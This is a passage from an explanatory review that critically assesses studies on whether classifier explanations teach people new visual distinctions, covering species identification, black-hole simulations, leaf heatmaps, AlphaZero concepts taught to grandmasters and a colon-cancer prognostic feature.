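Choosing the pictures well raised scores by 15 points, and adding the explanations raised them by another 3 or 4. Individual scores had standard deviations of 18 to 24 points, so the gain from the explanations was smaller than its standard error and could be due to chance.

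Adding explanations to random pictures had a larger effect, from 65.2% to 74.6%. But Wang and Vasconcelos evidently took the 65.2% from Mac Aodha and colleagues, who had reported the same figure three years earlier. The two groups of learners were therefore recruited years apart, and some of the difference could come from the people or the teaching website.

Both programs often choose pictures in which the butterfly is in an unusual pose, partly hidden, camouflaged or shown at low resolution. Wang and Vasconcelos think that such pictures force people to attend to the features that really separate the species. Mac Aodha and colleagues take almost the opposite view and prefer typical pictures. A classifier can also be useful for teaching without anyone looking inside it, because MaxGrad needs only the network's scores. A well-chosen set of photographs might be most of what a birdwatcher needs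 for practice.

Wang and Vasconcelos wanted to train cheap annotators, so they also had people learn five species of gull and then label photographs for a new classifier. When trained only on 150 photographs labelled by experts, the classifier correctly identified 58.3% of the test photographs. Adding labels from people who had studied MaxGrad's pictures without explanations lowered this to 56.3%, while adding labels from people taught with CMaxGrad raised it to 60.2%. The explanations seem to have improved the labels somewhat, but the classifier's accuracy is only an indirect measure of how well people could identify gulls.

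### Highlights that stay on during the test

In *Making a Bird AI Expert Work for You and Me*, Chang, Pang and colleagues (2021) tried to leave out of the explanation whatever a beginner would notice anyway. Their program finds the regions a bird classifier relies on and removes those that match what ordinary people mention when they describe the photograph. For example, if everybody says the bird is yellow, the program highlights something else.

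In the first round, 200 people answered 300 questions each. Every question showed one bird and asked which of five others belonged to the same species. Chang and colleagues then selected 50 people from the top, middle and bottom of the ranking. At least a day later, these people retried the questions they had got wrong, 2,407 in total, now with the three most important regions highlighted on the first bird. They corrected 53.4% of their mistakes. The weakest and strongest participants benefited about equally, correcting 52.6% and 54.9% of their mistakes.

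This figure is hard to interpret because Chang and colleagues report no second attempt without highlights. Random guessing among five birds is right 20% of the time, and anyone who had made a careless mistake in the first round would have had a good chance of correcting it unaided. To disguise the purpose of the second round, they also included questions that people had answered correctly the first time, but they left those answers out of the count. The published figures therefore don't show how many right answers the highlights led people to change to wrong ones.

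The comparison between different kinds of highlight avoids most of these problems. Participants corrected 40.0% of their mistakes when the program highlighted the regions that people mention in their descriptions, and 47.1% when it highlighted the regions that the classifier relies on, including any that people already notice. Removing the familiar regions therefore seems to make an explanation more useful. Participants did markedly worse with seven highlights, and complained that they couldn't make sense of so much clutter.

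People could still see the highlights when they answered, so the experiment measures assistance more than learning. Someone who can match two gulls while a program highlights the right part of the head might not be able to do it without that help.

### Three minutes of butterflies

The largest gain on butterflies comes from DIFFusion, the method that turns a monarch into a viceroy by adding a black line. Chiquier and colleagues ran two studies, each with three groups of ten. The participants were student volunteers who received baked goods and knew nothing about the subject beforehand. Everyone studied for three minutes and then labelled 50 pictures, 25 from each class.

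The first group studied a folder of labelled pictures for all three minutes. The other two groups spent one minute on the folder and two minutes on videos showing a real picture changing into its edited version, with one minute for each direction. The second group saw edits from the best competing method, which learns a new "word" for each class and uses it to edit the picture. The third group saw edits made by DIFFusion.

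| Study material | Butterflies: average (standard deviation) | Black holes: average (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled pictures only | 61.6% (22.8) | 78.6% (13.7) |
| With edits by the competing method | 62.8% (16.8) | 77.2% (11.5) |
| With edits by DIFFusion | 87.8% (10.4) | 90.8% (4.8) |

If DIFFusion's edits were no better than plain pictures, a gap as large as the one for butterflies would occur by chance about four times in a thousand (p = 0.004), and one as large as the gap for black holes would occur 16 times in a thousand. The groups were small, but the effect was large enough to detect.

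The second group is a control, as the random highlights were for the warblers. Its members also watched one animal turn into another, but they learned no more than people with a folder of pictures. In Chiquier and colleagues' examples, the competing method's butterflies lack the line across the wing. Seeing the field mark in the edit apparently helped people learn, rather than the novelty of watching a video.

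Nine of the ten people who studied DIFFusion's butterflies scored above 80%, while scores in the first group varied widely around an average not far above chance. Only some people seem to find the line on their own within three minutes, so an explanation may be most useful to those who wouldn't have found it.

### The black-hole study

Of these trials, only Chiquier and colleagues' second study comes with a claim of new scientific knowledge. Its pictures show simulations of gas falling into a black hole, under two assumptions about the magnetic field. In MAD (magnetically arrested) simulations, the field becomes strong enough to hold back the gas, while in SANE (standard and normal evolution) simulations it doesn't. DIFFusion turned pictures of one kind into the other. On their project page, Chiquier and colleagues say they noticed that SANE pictures tend to have more uniform wisps, and MAD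 pictures a more prominent photon ring, a bright ring of light around the black hole.

They write that black-hole experts had not identified these features, because astronomers have no established way to describe in words how the two kinds of picture differ. This is plausible, and co-author Katherine Bouman, who works on imaging black holes, should know. But the claim comes from the people who made the discovery. A convincing case would include a search of the literature on these simulations and descriptions of the difference from several specialists who had not yet seen the edited pictures.

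The user study shows that the edits helped students sort the pictures, but it can't settle whether specialists already knew about the ring, because its participants were novices. Untrained people in the control group scored 78.6% after three minutes with ordinary labelled pictures, so at least some of the difference is easy to see. Specialists who look at such pictures every day have probably seen it too, even if nobody has written it down.

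The test also didn't show which feature people used. They may have relied on the wisps, the ring, the overall brightness or something nobody has mentioned. Chiquier and colleagues could test whether people used the ring by editing only the ring in a set of test pictures and checking whether people changed their answers.

### Comparing the trials

The control groups' accuracy varied widely across these trials, so raw gains are hard to compare. The last column below shows how much lower the error rate was for people who had explanations, as a share of the control group's error rate. For example, a rise in accuracy from 80% to 90% halves the error rate, as does a rise from 60% to 80%.

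| Trial | Classes | People | Control group studied | Errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mac Aodha and colleagues, butterflies | 5 | about 40 per group | Random pictures | 6% |
| Mac Aodha and colleagues, retinal scans | 3 | about 40 per group | Random pictures | 24% |
| Goyal and colleagues, birds | 2 | 26 in all | Pictures with right-or-wrong feedback | 27% |
| Wang and Vasconcelos, warblers | 2 | not in the main text | Fully lit pictures | 78% |
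| Wang and Vasconcelos, butterflies | 5 | 40 per group | MaxGrad's pictures | 14% |
| Chiquier and colleagues, butterflies | 2 | 10 per group | Labelled pictures | 68% |
| Chiquier and colleagues, black holes | 2 | 10 per group | Labelled pictures | 57% |

All the differences are in the same direction, which would be unlikely if explanations did nothing. The size of the effect is much less certain. The three largest effects come from trials in which people learned only two classes and saw a contrast between them repeatedly, not just after a mistake. This may well be the best way to use an explanation. But those trials also had the smallest groups or no reported group size, and published effects from small trials tend to be exaggerated, because a method that happens to do badly in a small trial is less likely to be published.

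The trials also gave both groups the same number of pictures or the same few minutes. They show that people learn more in a short lesson when they see explanations, but the control group might well have caught up after another half hour of practice. Mac Aodha and colleagues expected longer lessons to improve scores but also to strain people's attention.

A field guide's description would be a harder comparison, but none of the control groups received anything like one. For the monarch and the viceroy, that description is one sentence: the viceroy has a black line across its hindwing. Someone who spent ten seconds reading it next to two labelled photographs might score as well as the DIFFusion group. These trials therefore don't show that a classifier's explanation is the best way to learn species that already have a good guide. They are more relevant to the many plants and insects without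 one, since the program needs only labelled photographs.

Experts already knew nearly all the differences that people learned, because otherwise they could not have supplied the labels. So the results are evidence about what is new to a learner, with the black-hole pictures as the one possible exception.

It is also unclear how long the learning lasts. Learners took the tests soon after the lesson, except in Chang and colleagues' experiment, where the one-day delay came before learners saw the highlights. To measure retention, researchers would have to call people back a week later and test them on new photographs without help. People who learned through ordinary practice might do better on such a test than people who were shown highlighted regions, because they had to find the difference themselves and may remember it longer.

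The test pictures were also easier in some ways than real encounters. Mac Aodha and colleagues cropped each photograph around the butterfly, and an animal in a photograph doesn't move, whereas a viceroy in a meadow may close its wings or fly off before anyone has seen the line. The test pictures usually came from the same collections as the teaching pictures, so learners, like classifiers, could have relied on shortcuts.

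Birdwatchers seem to want this kind of teaching. In *Enabling Human-In-The-Loop Interpretability Methods of Machine Learning Models*, a design thesis at Delft University of Technology, Zeng (2021) found that birders with little or no experience cared much more about learning to tell birds apart than about why an identification app had reached its answer. Zeng designed a learning platform where users describe the highlighted parts of a bird in words. In an earlier test of that task, more than 93% of the descriptions were correct on average. Three people tried the final prototype and liked it, but their feedback was about how easy it was to use. Zeng still had to assume that describing the highlights would make users better at identifying birds.

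## What have taxonomists learned from species classifiers?

Unlike beginners, specialists know which traits the literature already describes, so they can tell when a classifier's heatmap highlights something unexpected. Since 2016, biologists have compared heatmaps with expert knowledge for leaves, bark, bats, salamanders, fishes, snails and moth pupae. Most of the heatmaps highlighted traits that specialists already used. The best evidence that a classifier can reveal neglected traits comes from leaves.

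### Leaves

Botanists prefer to identify plants by their flowers, but most fossil leaves are found without them. Most of the more than 400 families of flowering plants have no established leaf characters for identifying fossils, and museums hold millions of fossil leaves with a doubtful identification or none. So there is far more left to discover about leaves than about bird plumage, which field guides already describe in detail.

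Wilf, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Computer vision cracks the leaf code*, trained a program to assign leaves to 19 plant families. They used photographs of 7,597 cleared leaves, which are bleached and then stained to make the veins stand out. The program was right 72% of the time, compared with 5.6% for guessing. According to the American Society for Cell Biology, the leaves came from 6,949 species, so most species had only one leaf. The program therefore usually had to classify leaves from species missing from its training photographs, which it couldn't do by memorising species.

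The program worked on patches of 16 by 16 pixels, from photographs scaled to 1,024 pixels on the longest side. According to Penn State, Wilf's university, it built a dictionary of more than 1,000 visual elements. It then learned how strongly each element counted towards each family. On the heatmaps, a red square marks a patch that matched an important element, and a deeper red means a larger weight. Brown University's *Computer vision can help classify leaves* (2016) quotes the researchers as concluding that their results "have opened a tap of novel, valuable botanical characters", but someone still had to work out what the red squares had in common.

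Spagnuolo, Wilf and Serre (2022), in *Decoding family-level features for modern and fossil leaves from computer-vision heat maps*, attempted this for every family with more than 50 published heatmaps. That gave them 3,114 heatmaps from 14 families. They proceeded as follows:

1. On each heatmap, they marked the five reddest squares by eye, and the single reddest of those.
2. For each square, they recorded which of 21 locations it touched, such as the tip of a tooth, the margin near the base of the leaf, or a secondary vein (a branch of the main vein). Three of the 21 were signs of noise, such as a square that lay off the leaf.
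3. They averaged the results for each family. A score of 2.7 for tooth tips means that 2.7 of the five squares touched one on average.

Some of the results were familiar to botanists and others were not:

| Family | Notable location | Average number of the five squares | Did botanists already use it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birch | Tips of the teeth | 2.7 | Yes |
| Myrtle | Secondary veins, including one that runs along the margin | 2.9 | Yes, the vein along the margin |
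| Rose | Tips of the teeth | 1.8 | Yes, but not all the details of the tips |
| Willow | Secondary veins | 1.7 | No, they use the teeth |
| Spindle | Junctions of the main vein with its branches | 0.5, the most of any family | No |
| Custard apple | Margin near the base | 2.3 | No |
| Coffee | Margin near the tip | 1.2 | No |

People recognise living members of the coffee family by their stipules, small outgrowths between the leaf stalks, but the photographs don't show these and fossils rarely preserve them. The program still identified 90% of the family's leaves correctly. In about 70% of the heatmaps, the reddest square touched the leaf margin near the tip. Botanists have generally paid little attention to the margins of toothless leaves like these.

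Spagnuolo and colleagues suspect that the program responds to very slight curves in the margin, a signal they call a "new and promising discovery". But they did not measure the curves, and the program could also be responding to the stain. *Explainable growth stage classification of cacao (Theobroma cacao L.) leaves* (2026) raises this possibility about its own heatmaps, which highlighted the veins of cacao leaves.

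Tooth tips were important in both the birch and rose families, yet the program told the two apart accurately. Spagnuolo and colleagues infer that the tips differ in ways nobody has described. They may well be right, but the program could also have separated the families using other parts of the leaf, since the rose family had more red squares on its inner veins.

The willow family shows that a heatmap can miss a good trait. Botanists know the family for a distinctive type of tooth, and more than 60% of its leaves in the collection had teeth, but few red squares fell on them. The tooth is still useful for identification, but the program used other evidence. Its patches were also too small to capture large patterns, such as main veins that fan out from the base of the leaf.

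Spagnuolo scored every heatmap for these families, so Spagnuolo and colleagues couldn't select only the favorable ones. But nobody else scored them, and the team compared the families with one another rather than with randomly placed squares. Many random squares would also touch a secondary vein, because these veins cross most of a leaf. In the rose family, an average of 0.7 of the five reddest squares fell where the stalk had been digitally removed, and 0.9 fell on damaged parts of the leaf. Up to a third of that family's reddest squares may therefore have little to do with its anatomy, although the team considers the noise low overall.

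They write that they did not try to define new characters, and that people will probably never be able to put most of the program's patterns into words. As an informal demonstration, they looked through photographs of fossils for similar features and marked some by eye. They did not ask botanists to identify new leaves by the coffee family's margins without the program, so the margins are promising but untested. In 2022, no published program could identify fossil leaves. Rodriguez, Fel and colleagues have since built a deep neural network to do this, described in *Fossil Leaf Lens*. Such networks can also respond to larger patterns.

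### Maps that agree with the experts

Horseshoe bats have a noseleaf, a fold of skin on the muzzle whose shape differs between species. Cao, Wang and colleagues trained networks on 879 photographs of seven kinds of horseshoe bat from southern China (*Fine-grained image classification on bats using VGG16-CBAM*, 2024). Their best network identified 92% of the test photographs correctly. Its Grad-CAM heatmaps fell mainly on the noseleaf and ears, which bat specialists also use to tell species apart, and Cao and colleagues took this as support for their method.

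This is weaker support than it seems, because the photographs show bats' faces against a black background, so a network that uses any part of the bat will often use the noseleaf or the ears. The maps did reveal a fault in the two least accurate networks, which relied mainly on the background.

Cao and colleagues also noticed that the networks seemed to use fur colour and the relative sizes of the nose and ears, which specialists use less. These might be neglected traits, but Cao and colleagues warn that the differences may come from photographing a three-dimensional animal, or may separate only the populations they sampled. They did not measure these traits on other bats and left the question for later work.

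Chinese giant salamanders introduced to Japan have interbred with the threatened native species, and it takes an expert or a DNA test to recognise the hybrids. In *Identification of hybrids*, Takaya, Taguchi and Ise (2023) trained a network on pictures of five native animals and five hybrids, and it correctly classified all 1,881 test pictures. The heatmaps highlighted large black spots on the heads of the native salamanders and broad pale areas on the hybrids. Experts also use the difference in the spots to tell the two apart.

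The test pictures came from videos of only 21 animals, and differences in filming could explain the perfect score. Takaya and colleagues filmed all the native salamanders on one day in August with one model of iPhone, and all the hybrids on one day in November with another. The classifier could have separated the groups by the light or the phones' colour processing. The heatmaps would not necessarily reveal this, because a program had cropped every picture to the animal's head. Takaya and colleagues call for tests with pictures from other dates and places. They also suggest using the heatmaps to teach the public to recognise hybrids, but they did not test whether people could learn this way.

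In *Integrating deep learning, biological hierarchies, and high-resolution imagery*, Reginato and Brandl (2026) trained a network on about 26,500 photographs of 113 species of small reef fish. For dwarfgobies, a group of more than 130 species that often differ only in small details of colour, they compared the network's attention maps with a published identification key. On *Eviota infulata*, the map highlighted the area of a W-shaped black mark above the pectoral fin, which is the main mark that experts use.

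Reginato and Brandl show maps for three dwarfgoby species, chosen because they "exemplify this alignment". All the maps they compared with the key came from correctly identified photographs, and they don't report how often the maps matched it. They also judged the matches by eye, which leaves a lot of room for interpretation. According to the key, *E. infulata* has no distinct black spot at the base of the tail. The map was faint there, and Reginato and Brandl counted this as agreement. They could also have counted a bright area as agreement, by saying that the network used the spot's absence to identify the species. They did not test whether any trait could be used to identify new fish without the network.

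If a classifier's heatmap falls on a feature that experts use, such as a bat's noseleaf, the classifier is less likely to be relying on the background, and people who want to survey bats have more reason to trust it. But the heatmap teaches a bat specialist nothing new about bats. It is also reassuring only if it accurately shows what the model relies on, as Bent, Houliston and colleagues (2026) stress in *Explainable AI for Biodiversity Monitoring and Ecological Image Analysis*. They also cite a study in which a classifier could separate groups of birds by the habitat in the background.

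Researchers have good reasons to report heatmaps that match known traits. Most of these papers present a new identification tool and include heatmaps to show that it works properly, so a heatmap that highlights something else looks like a fault. But researchers who accept only heatmaps that match known traits will dismiss any that show an unknown trait. To avoid this, they could decide in advance which photographs to examine, score all of them, and check consistent mismatches on real specimens.

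### Cues that experts could not interpret

Two networks can be almost equally accurate and still produce very different maps. In *Identifying and extracting bark key features of 42 tree species*, Kim, Hong and colleagues (2022) trained an older, simpler network, VGG-16, and a newer one, EfficientNet, on 9,375 photographs of bark. VGG-16 identified 90.7% of the test pictures correctly and EfficientNet 91.0%.

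VGG-16's maps highlighted features people can easily see, such as blisters on firs, horizontal pores on birches and vertical cracks on oaks. Kim and colleagues compiled these into a list of diagnostic features for each species. EfficientNet's maps highlighted much smaller areas, many of which did not match these features. Some were on moss, knots, leaves or the background. Someone who had examined only VGG-16 would have concluded that networks identify trees much as people do.

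Kim and colleagues suggest that EfficientNet, the more complex network, may find fine local detail that VGG-16 misses, but may also rely on peculiarities of individual trees. They also tested both networks on 20 species absent from the training set. VGG-16 assigned 42.0% of these pictures to a species of the correct genus, and EfficientNet 37.8%. This modest difference suggests that the visible features VGG-16 used may generalise better, but it doesn't show whether EfficientNet's small patches were meaningless or contained traits too fine for people to notice. The list of features might be useful to foresters, since botanists have described bark much less thoroughly than leaves or flowers, but Kim and colleagues did not have anyone use it to identify new trees.

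Sometimes a heatmap shows nothing that a person can use. *MFCIS* (2021) describes a program that identifies cultivated plant varieties from their leaves. Its developers compared heatmaps of correctly and incorrectly classified leaves from the same varieties but "failed to locate the important leaf areas", so they had no trait to test.

A study of moth pupae may help explain such failures. Li and Li (2026), in *Deep Learning-Based Image Classification of Pupae from 11 Lepidoptera Pest Species*, trained six networks on photographs of pupae taken from many angles. The most accurate, a vision transformer, was right 98.7% of the time, although taxonomists rarely identify these moths at the pupal stage. But its heatmaps sometimes highlighted the background or tiny patches. The heatmaps from two slightly less accurate networks of an older type covered more of the body, including the spines and breathing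 holes that taxonomists examine.

Li and Li argue that taxonomists look for discrete characters, which are most valuable when they don't overlap between species, whereas a network gives some weight to every visible feature and combines them all. They compare the network's approach to the way an experienced taxonomist recognises a specimen at a glance. Their account of the network is an interpretation, because a heatmap cannot show how a network combines features.

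Combining several measurements can separate species that overlap too much to be told apart reliably by any one of them. Suppose ten independent measurements each follow a bell curve and differ between two species by one standard deviation. The best rule based on a single measurement would identify about 69% of specimens correctly, while a rule that added up all ten would identify about 94%. A taxonomist who looked inside a classifier that used the second rule would find no single diagnostic trait. The classifier could still reveal a real difference between the species, but a field guide couldn't reduce it to an instruction such as "look for the black line".

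A network can also miss an obvious character because it weighs everything. Li and Li's networks repeatedly confused the pupae of three moth species that specialists can separate by details such as the pits on the abdomen and the spines at its tip. Most of the misclassified pictures showed the same two specimens from angles at which these details may have been hard to see. Li and Li confirmed the species by examining adult moths reared from the same groups. They did not test whether a person could identify new pupae from the regions the networks highlighted.

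### Snails from different springs

Snails of the genus *Radomaniola* are 2 to 4 millimetres long and live in springs and streams, mainly in the Balkans. The species look alike, so specialists tell them apart mainly by DNA and small anatomical differences. *Speeding up taxonomy in the digital age* (Vetter, Ahsan and colleagues, 2026) trained networks to identify 20 of these species from 697 specimens.

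The specimens came from 31 sites, each with only one species, so a program could identify the species by recognising the site. Vetter and colleagues showed this by giving a simple program only each site's coordinates, temperature, rainfall and elevation. It named every species correctly. They then removed these data, erased the backgrounds of the photographs, and gave all the snail shells the same size and orientation.

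Even after these precautions, the networks did badly at new sites. One network used the cleaned photographs, shell measurements and broad information about the site, such as the country. Vetter and colleagues measured its performance with the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and is lowered by both missed specimens and false alarms. Its average score across species was 0.86 at sites included in the training set but only 0.14 at six sites that were not.

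The heatmaps did not show this, because they highlighted the whorls, the opening and the tip of the shell whether the network was right or wrong. A specialist who saw only the maps could reasonably have concluded that the network had learned how the species' shells differ. But when Vetter and colleagues examined the lists of numbers the networks used to represent each snail, they found that the snails clustered by collection site rather than by species.

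Vetter and colleagues argue that this pattern reflects real biology. Shells from one spring look alike, while shells of the same species from two springs can differ almost as much as shells of different species. This fits earlier evidence that shell shape in the genus does not follow ancestry. But the resolution of the photographs also differed between sites, and the pattern may instead come from traces of that difference left after processing. Adding a few labelled snails from a new site quickly restored the network's accuracy, though this would happen under either explanation. Researchers could decide between the two by photographing shells from many springs again under identical conditions.

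If Vetter and colleagues are right, taxonomists have learned that shell shape is an unreliable guide to species in this genus. The evidence came from testing the networks at new sites and examining how they grouped the snails. The heatmaps did not reveal any shell trait that a specialist could check without the network.

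## Have explanations given experts new knowledge in other fields?

The labels on bird photographs come from people who can already tell the species apart, so a classifier trained on those labels mostly learns what those people know. In chess and medicine, a network can learn from outcomes that no expert has to judge, such as who won a game or how long a patient lived, so it may pick up a pattern that specialists have missed. These fields also have the best evidence that specialists learned such a pattern and could use it without the model.

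### Chess

Google DeepMind's program AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself and became stronger than any human player. It combines a network that evaluates positions and suggests moves with a search that follows those moves through many possible continuations. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022), McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues found many chess concepts that people already knew in the network's activations, although the network had never processed a human game. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked for concepts that people lacked and tried to teach them to four grandmasters who had all held world championship titles.

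They treat a concept as a direction in the network's activations, like the concept vector for a tern's black bill tip. But nobody has to sort the examples by hand, because AlphaZero's search does it. For any position, the search produces a continuation that AlphaZero prefers and others that it rejects. A program then looks for the simplest list of numbers *v* that scores the preferred continuation at least as high at every step:

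minimise Σ |v_i| subject to v · z_t⁺ ≥ v · z_t⁻ for every step *t*

Here z_t⁺ and z_t⁻ are the activations after *t* moves of the preferred and the rejected continuation. Keeping the sum small makes most entries of *v* zero, but *v* would be useless if every entry were zero. Schut and colleagues started from positions where two versions of AlphaZero, one slightly stronger, disagreed about the best move. AlphaZero probably learned whatever separates the two versions late in training, so that knowledge is unlikely to be elementary.

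Many of the resulting concepts were already familiar to players or applied to only one position, so Schut and colleagues used two filters. The first tests whether a concept is teachable. The student is an earlier version of AlphaZero that picks the same move as the final version in fewer than 20% of the positions that illustrate the concept. It trains on some of these positions and is tested on the rest. The concept passes if the student improves more than it does after training on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This filter removed 97.6% of the concepts.

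The second filter tests novelty. The program records the network's activations for positions from grandmasters' games and from AlphaZero's own games, and summarises each collection as a set of basic patterns. It then tries to rebuild *v* from each set:

novelty = error with patterns from human games − error with patterns from AlphaZero's games

A concept passed only if the result was positive for every number of patterns the program used. Another 27.1% failed, which left fewer than 20 of every 1,000 original candidates. This score measures what people play, which can differ from what they know. A grandmaster may understand a plan but avoid it because it is risky against a human opponent.

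Each grandmaster then worked on three or four concepts. They chose moves in four positions per concept, studied AlphaZero's continuations for the same positions, and chose moves in new positions. Nobody told them which positions illustrated which concept. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Correct before studying | Correct afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
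| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Their combined score rose from 25% to 47%. Scores rose for 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for 3 and fell for 2. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. That standard error looks too small, because 13 whole-number changes with this pattern would have a standard error of at least 0.3. Even with the larger figure, the gain is unlikely to be due to chance alone.

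But the grandmasters may have improved because they learned to expect strange moves, not because they learned the concepts. If so, studying AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated positions might also have helped them. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but think players at this level are hard to influence in this way. They ran a control with unrelated positions on the student network but not on people.

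In one example, a grandmaster moved a bishop to e3, a natural developing move. AlphaZero first puts the bishop on g5, where it provokes Black into advancing a pawn to attack it, and then retreats to e3. The pawn's advance weakens the defence of Black's king, which later allows White to give up the queen for a bishop and a knight. Without the pawn move, White would be losing. In another position that illustrates the same concept, a quiet queen move prepares a pawn sacrifice in front of White's own king.

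The grandmaster who studied this concept solved none of four puzzles beforehand and two of four afterwards. The concept is hard to describe, and Schut and colleagues concede that what the two positions have in common isn't obvious. Players have long known how to provoke weaknesses and sacrifice queens, so the new part seems to be a sense of when to combine these ideas. The grandmasters could apply it to unfamiliar positions without AlphaZero, although nobody had put it into words. Experienced birdwatchers have similar knowledge when they recognise a species by its general look. The experiment did not test whether the grandmasters played better chess afterwards.

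### Tumour cells next to fat

In colon cancer, people learned a pattern from a network and were able to describe it. *Interpretable survival prediction for colorectal cancer using deep learning* (Wulczyn, Steiner and colleagues, 2021) presents a network that predicts survival from microscope slides of stage II and III tumours. At these stages, doctors use the prognosis to help decide on chemotherapy. The researchers developed the survival network using slides from 3,652 patients in Graz, Austria, and did not tell it which features of the tissue might matter.

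The network gives each patient a risk score f(X), where X stands for the patient's slides. Training maximises the product

Π_i [ exp(f(X_i)) / Σ_j exp(f(X_j)) ]

with one factor for each patient *i* who died of the cancer. The sum covers everyone whose follow-up lasted at least until that death. The formula has the same form as the one for species probabilities: each factor is the probability, according to the model, that patient *i* would be the one of this group to die at that moment. In two sets of patients held back from development, the network separated those who died of the cancer within five years from those who didn't with an AUC of about 0.7. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen patient who died had the higher risk score, so guessing gives 0.5.

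Wulczyn and colleagues first tried to explain the scores using what pathologists and doctors already record, such as the tumour's depth, its grade and whether it has spread to lymph nodes. This information accounted for only 18% of the variation in the scores. They then used a different network to sort small patches of the slides into 200 clusters by appearance. The amounts of each cluster on a patient's slides accounted for 73% of the variation in one set of patients and 80% in the other. Three pathologists reviewed and described ten of the most informative clusters.

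In one cluster, small groups of abnormal tumour cells lay next to fat. Wulczyn and colleagues called this the tumour adipose feature. When they ran the survival network on individual patches, it gave those from this cluster an average risk score of 2.76, compared with 0.97 for the next highest cluster. This links the feature to the network's predictions, which the statistical association alone would not do. The amount of the feature on a patient's slides also predicted survival almost as well as the network, with AUCs of 0.661 and 0.682 compared with the network's 0.698 and 0.686.

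The feature predicted survival even among tumours in the same depth category. This matters because a tumour usually has to grow deep before it reaches much fat, so the feature could have been just a sign of depth, which pathologists already record. People could recognise the feature too. When five people sorted 200 patches, half of which showed it, the two pathologists were right 87.0% and 90.5% of the time. The three people without that training did slightly better on average, with 90.0%, 93.0% and 95.5%.

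*Pathologist Validation of a Machine Learning–Derived Feature for Colon Cancer Risk Stratification* (L’Imperio, Wulczyn and colleagues, 2023) tested whether pathologists could find the feature on whole slides, which is harder than recognising it in patches that a program has cut out. Two pathologists studied example pictures and practice cases, then used ordinary microscopes to examine glass slides from 258 patients in Monza, Italy. Without knowing how long the patients had lived, they recorded whether the feature was absent, present in one place, present in several places, or widespread.

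Patients with the feature in several places or more died at a rate 55% higher than other patients at the same stage (95% confidence interval 7% to 125%). For deaths from the cancer alone the increase was 86%, but there were only 36 such deaths and the result was not statistically significant (p = 0.07). The effect came from patients in whom the feature was widespread. Their overall death rate was 87% higher than that of patients without the feature, and their death rate from the cancer was more than twice as high. Smaller amounts made little or no difference, so a pathologist who recorded only whether the feature was present would lose most of its value.

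The two pathologists agreed on whether the feature was widespread in 90% of cases. Since it was not widespread in most patients, they would have agreed about 68% of the time by chance. The usual correction for this gives

κ = (0.90 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) ≈ 0.69

where 1 would be perfect agreement. L'Imperio and colleagues cite values of 0.23 to 0.28 for invasion of blood and lymph vessels on routinely stained slides, which pathologists have looked for in tumours for years.

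Google's *Learning from deep learning* (2023) calls this the first demonstration, to the company's knowledge, that medical experts can learn new prognostic features from machine learning. The validation used new patients from another country, but the research team was not independent, since many of those who discovered the feature also took part.

### Pathologists who found it without the network

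The claim that the feature was new needs some qualification, because in 2021, the year Wulczyn and colleagues published theirs, pathologists described a very similar feature that they had found by looking at slides. They called it SARIFA, for "Stroma AReactive Invasion Front Areas". A SARIFA is a place at the tumour's edge where a tumour gland or at least five tumour cells touch fat cells, with no inflammation or reactive connective tissue in between. *The SARIFA biomarker in the context of basic research of lipid-driven cancers* explains that the threshold of five distinguishes SARIFA from tumour budding, an older marker that covers clusters of up to four cells.

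Reitsam, Grosser and colleagues (2024), in *Converging deep learning and human-observed tumor-adipocyte interaction as a biomarker*, checked how far the two features overlap. All 25 patches most typical of the network-derived cluster met the pathologists' definition. So did 66.9% of the 175 patches they reviewed from the original study, but none of the 125 patches without the tumour adipose feature. This is unusually good evidence that the explanation led to something real, because people who had not used the network found nearly the same feature. It also means that pathologists would have learned about tumour cells and fat in 2021 even without the network.

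The human definition, which requires tumour cells to touch fat directly, may predict patients' outcomes better than the tumour adipose feature does. Reitsam and colleagues examined 138 cancers in which no tumour cells touched fat directly. About a third had the tumour adipose feature, usually because the cells were close to fat but separated from it, and these patients did not do significantly worse than the other patients in this group. But with only about 45 patients who had the feature, the comparison could easily have missed a moderate effect.

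More evidence now links direct contact between tumour and fat cells to worse survival. *Direct tumour–adipocyte contact / Stroma AReactive Invasion Front Area (TAC/SARIFA)* (Reitsam, Märkl and colleagues, 2026) combined seven groups of patients, 5,932 people in total, and found that those with direct contact died of their cancer at a rate 77% higher than those without it. All the studies looked back at past patients, and Reitsam and Märkl had worked on several of them. The patients were also classified by the pathologists' definition, so the result supports the network-derived feature only where the two overlap.

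*Predicting lymph node metastasis from primary tumor histology and clinicopathologic factors* also found a link with fat, in a different network, one trained to predict whether a tumour has spread to the lymph nodes. The cluster most strongly associated with spread showed inflammatory cells and fat, with occasional tumour cells. Beyond prognosis, these findings raise the question of whether fat cells help the tumour to grow. Reitsam and Grosser's group found that two genes involved in handling fatty acids were more active in patients with a poor prognosis, which fits this idea but doesn't establish it.

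### Men's and women's retinas

Eye doctors do not normally try to tell a man's retina from a woman's in a photograph, and they do no better than chance when asked to. Neural networks can do it. In 2023, Parsa Delavari, Ipek Oruc and colleagues used this task to test a procedure for discovery. They trained a network to identify a patient's sex, studied heatmaps of its decisions, and listed 14 guesses about how male and female retinas might differ.

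They then tested all 14 guesses on a separate set of photographs, and nine showed a significant difference. They tested those nine again on a third set, and five still showed one. Male eyes had longer blood vessels with more branches and branching points, and the vessels covered more of one quarter of the retina. The area around the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye, was also darker in male eyes. Four of the five findings concern the vessels, so they may largely be one difference measured in several ways.

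People came up with all 14 guesses by looking carefully at heatmaps. Five survived testing and nine failed, and the heatmaps alone gave no way to tell which would hold. The five successes are unlikely to be accidents, because if the team had tested nine false guesses at the usual 5% level in the last round, fewer than one would have passed on average.

Delavari and colleagues also taught the differences to 26 ophthalmologists, whose accuracy rose well above chance. The differences were new to these specialists and held in new photographs. The skill has no direct use in diagnosis, because doctors already know their patients' sex, but the same procedure would work for a disease whose signs in the eye nobody has described.

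### Faces and judges' decisions

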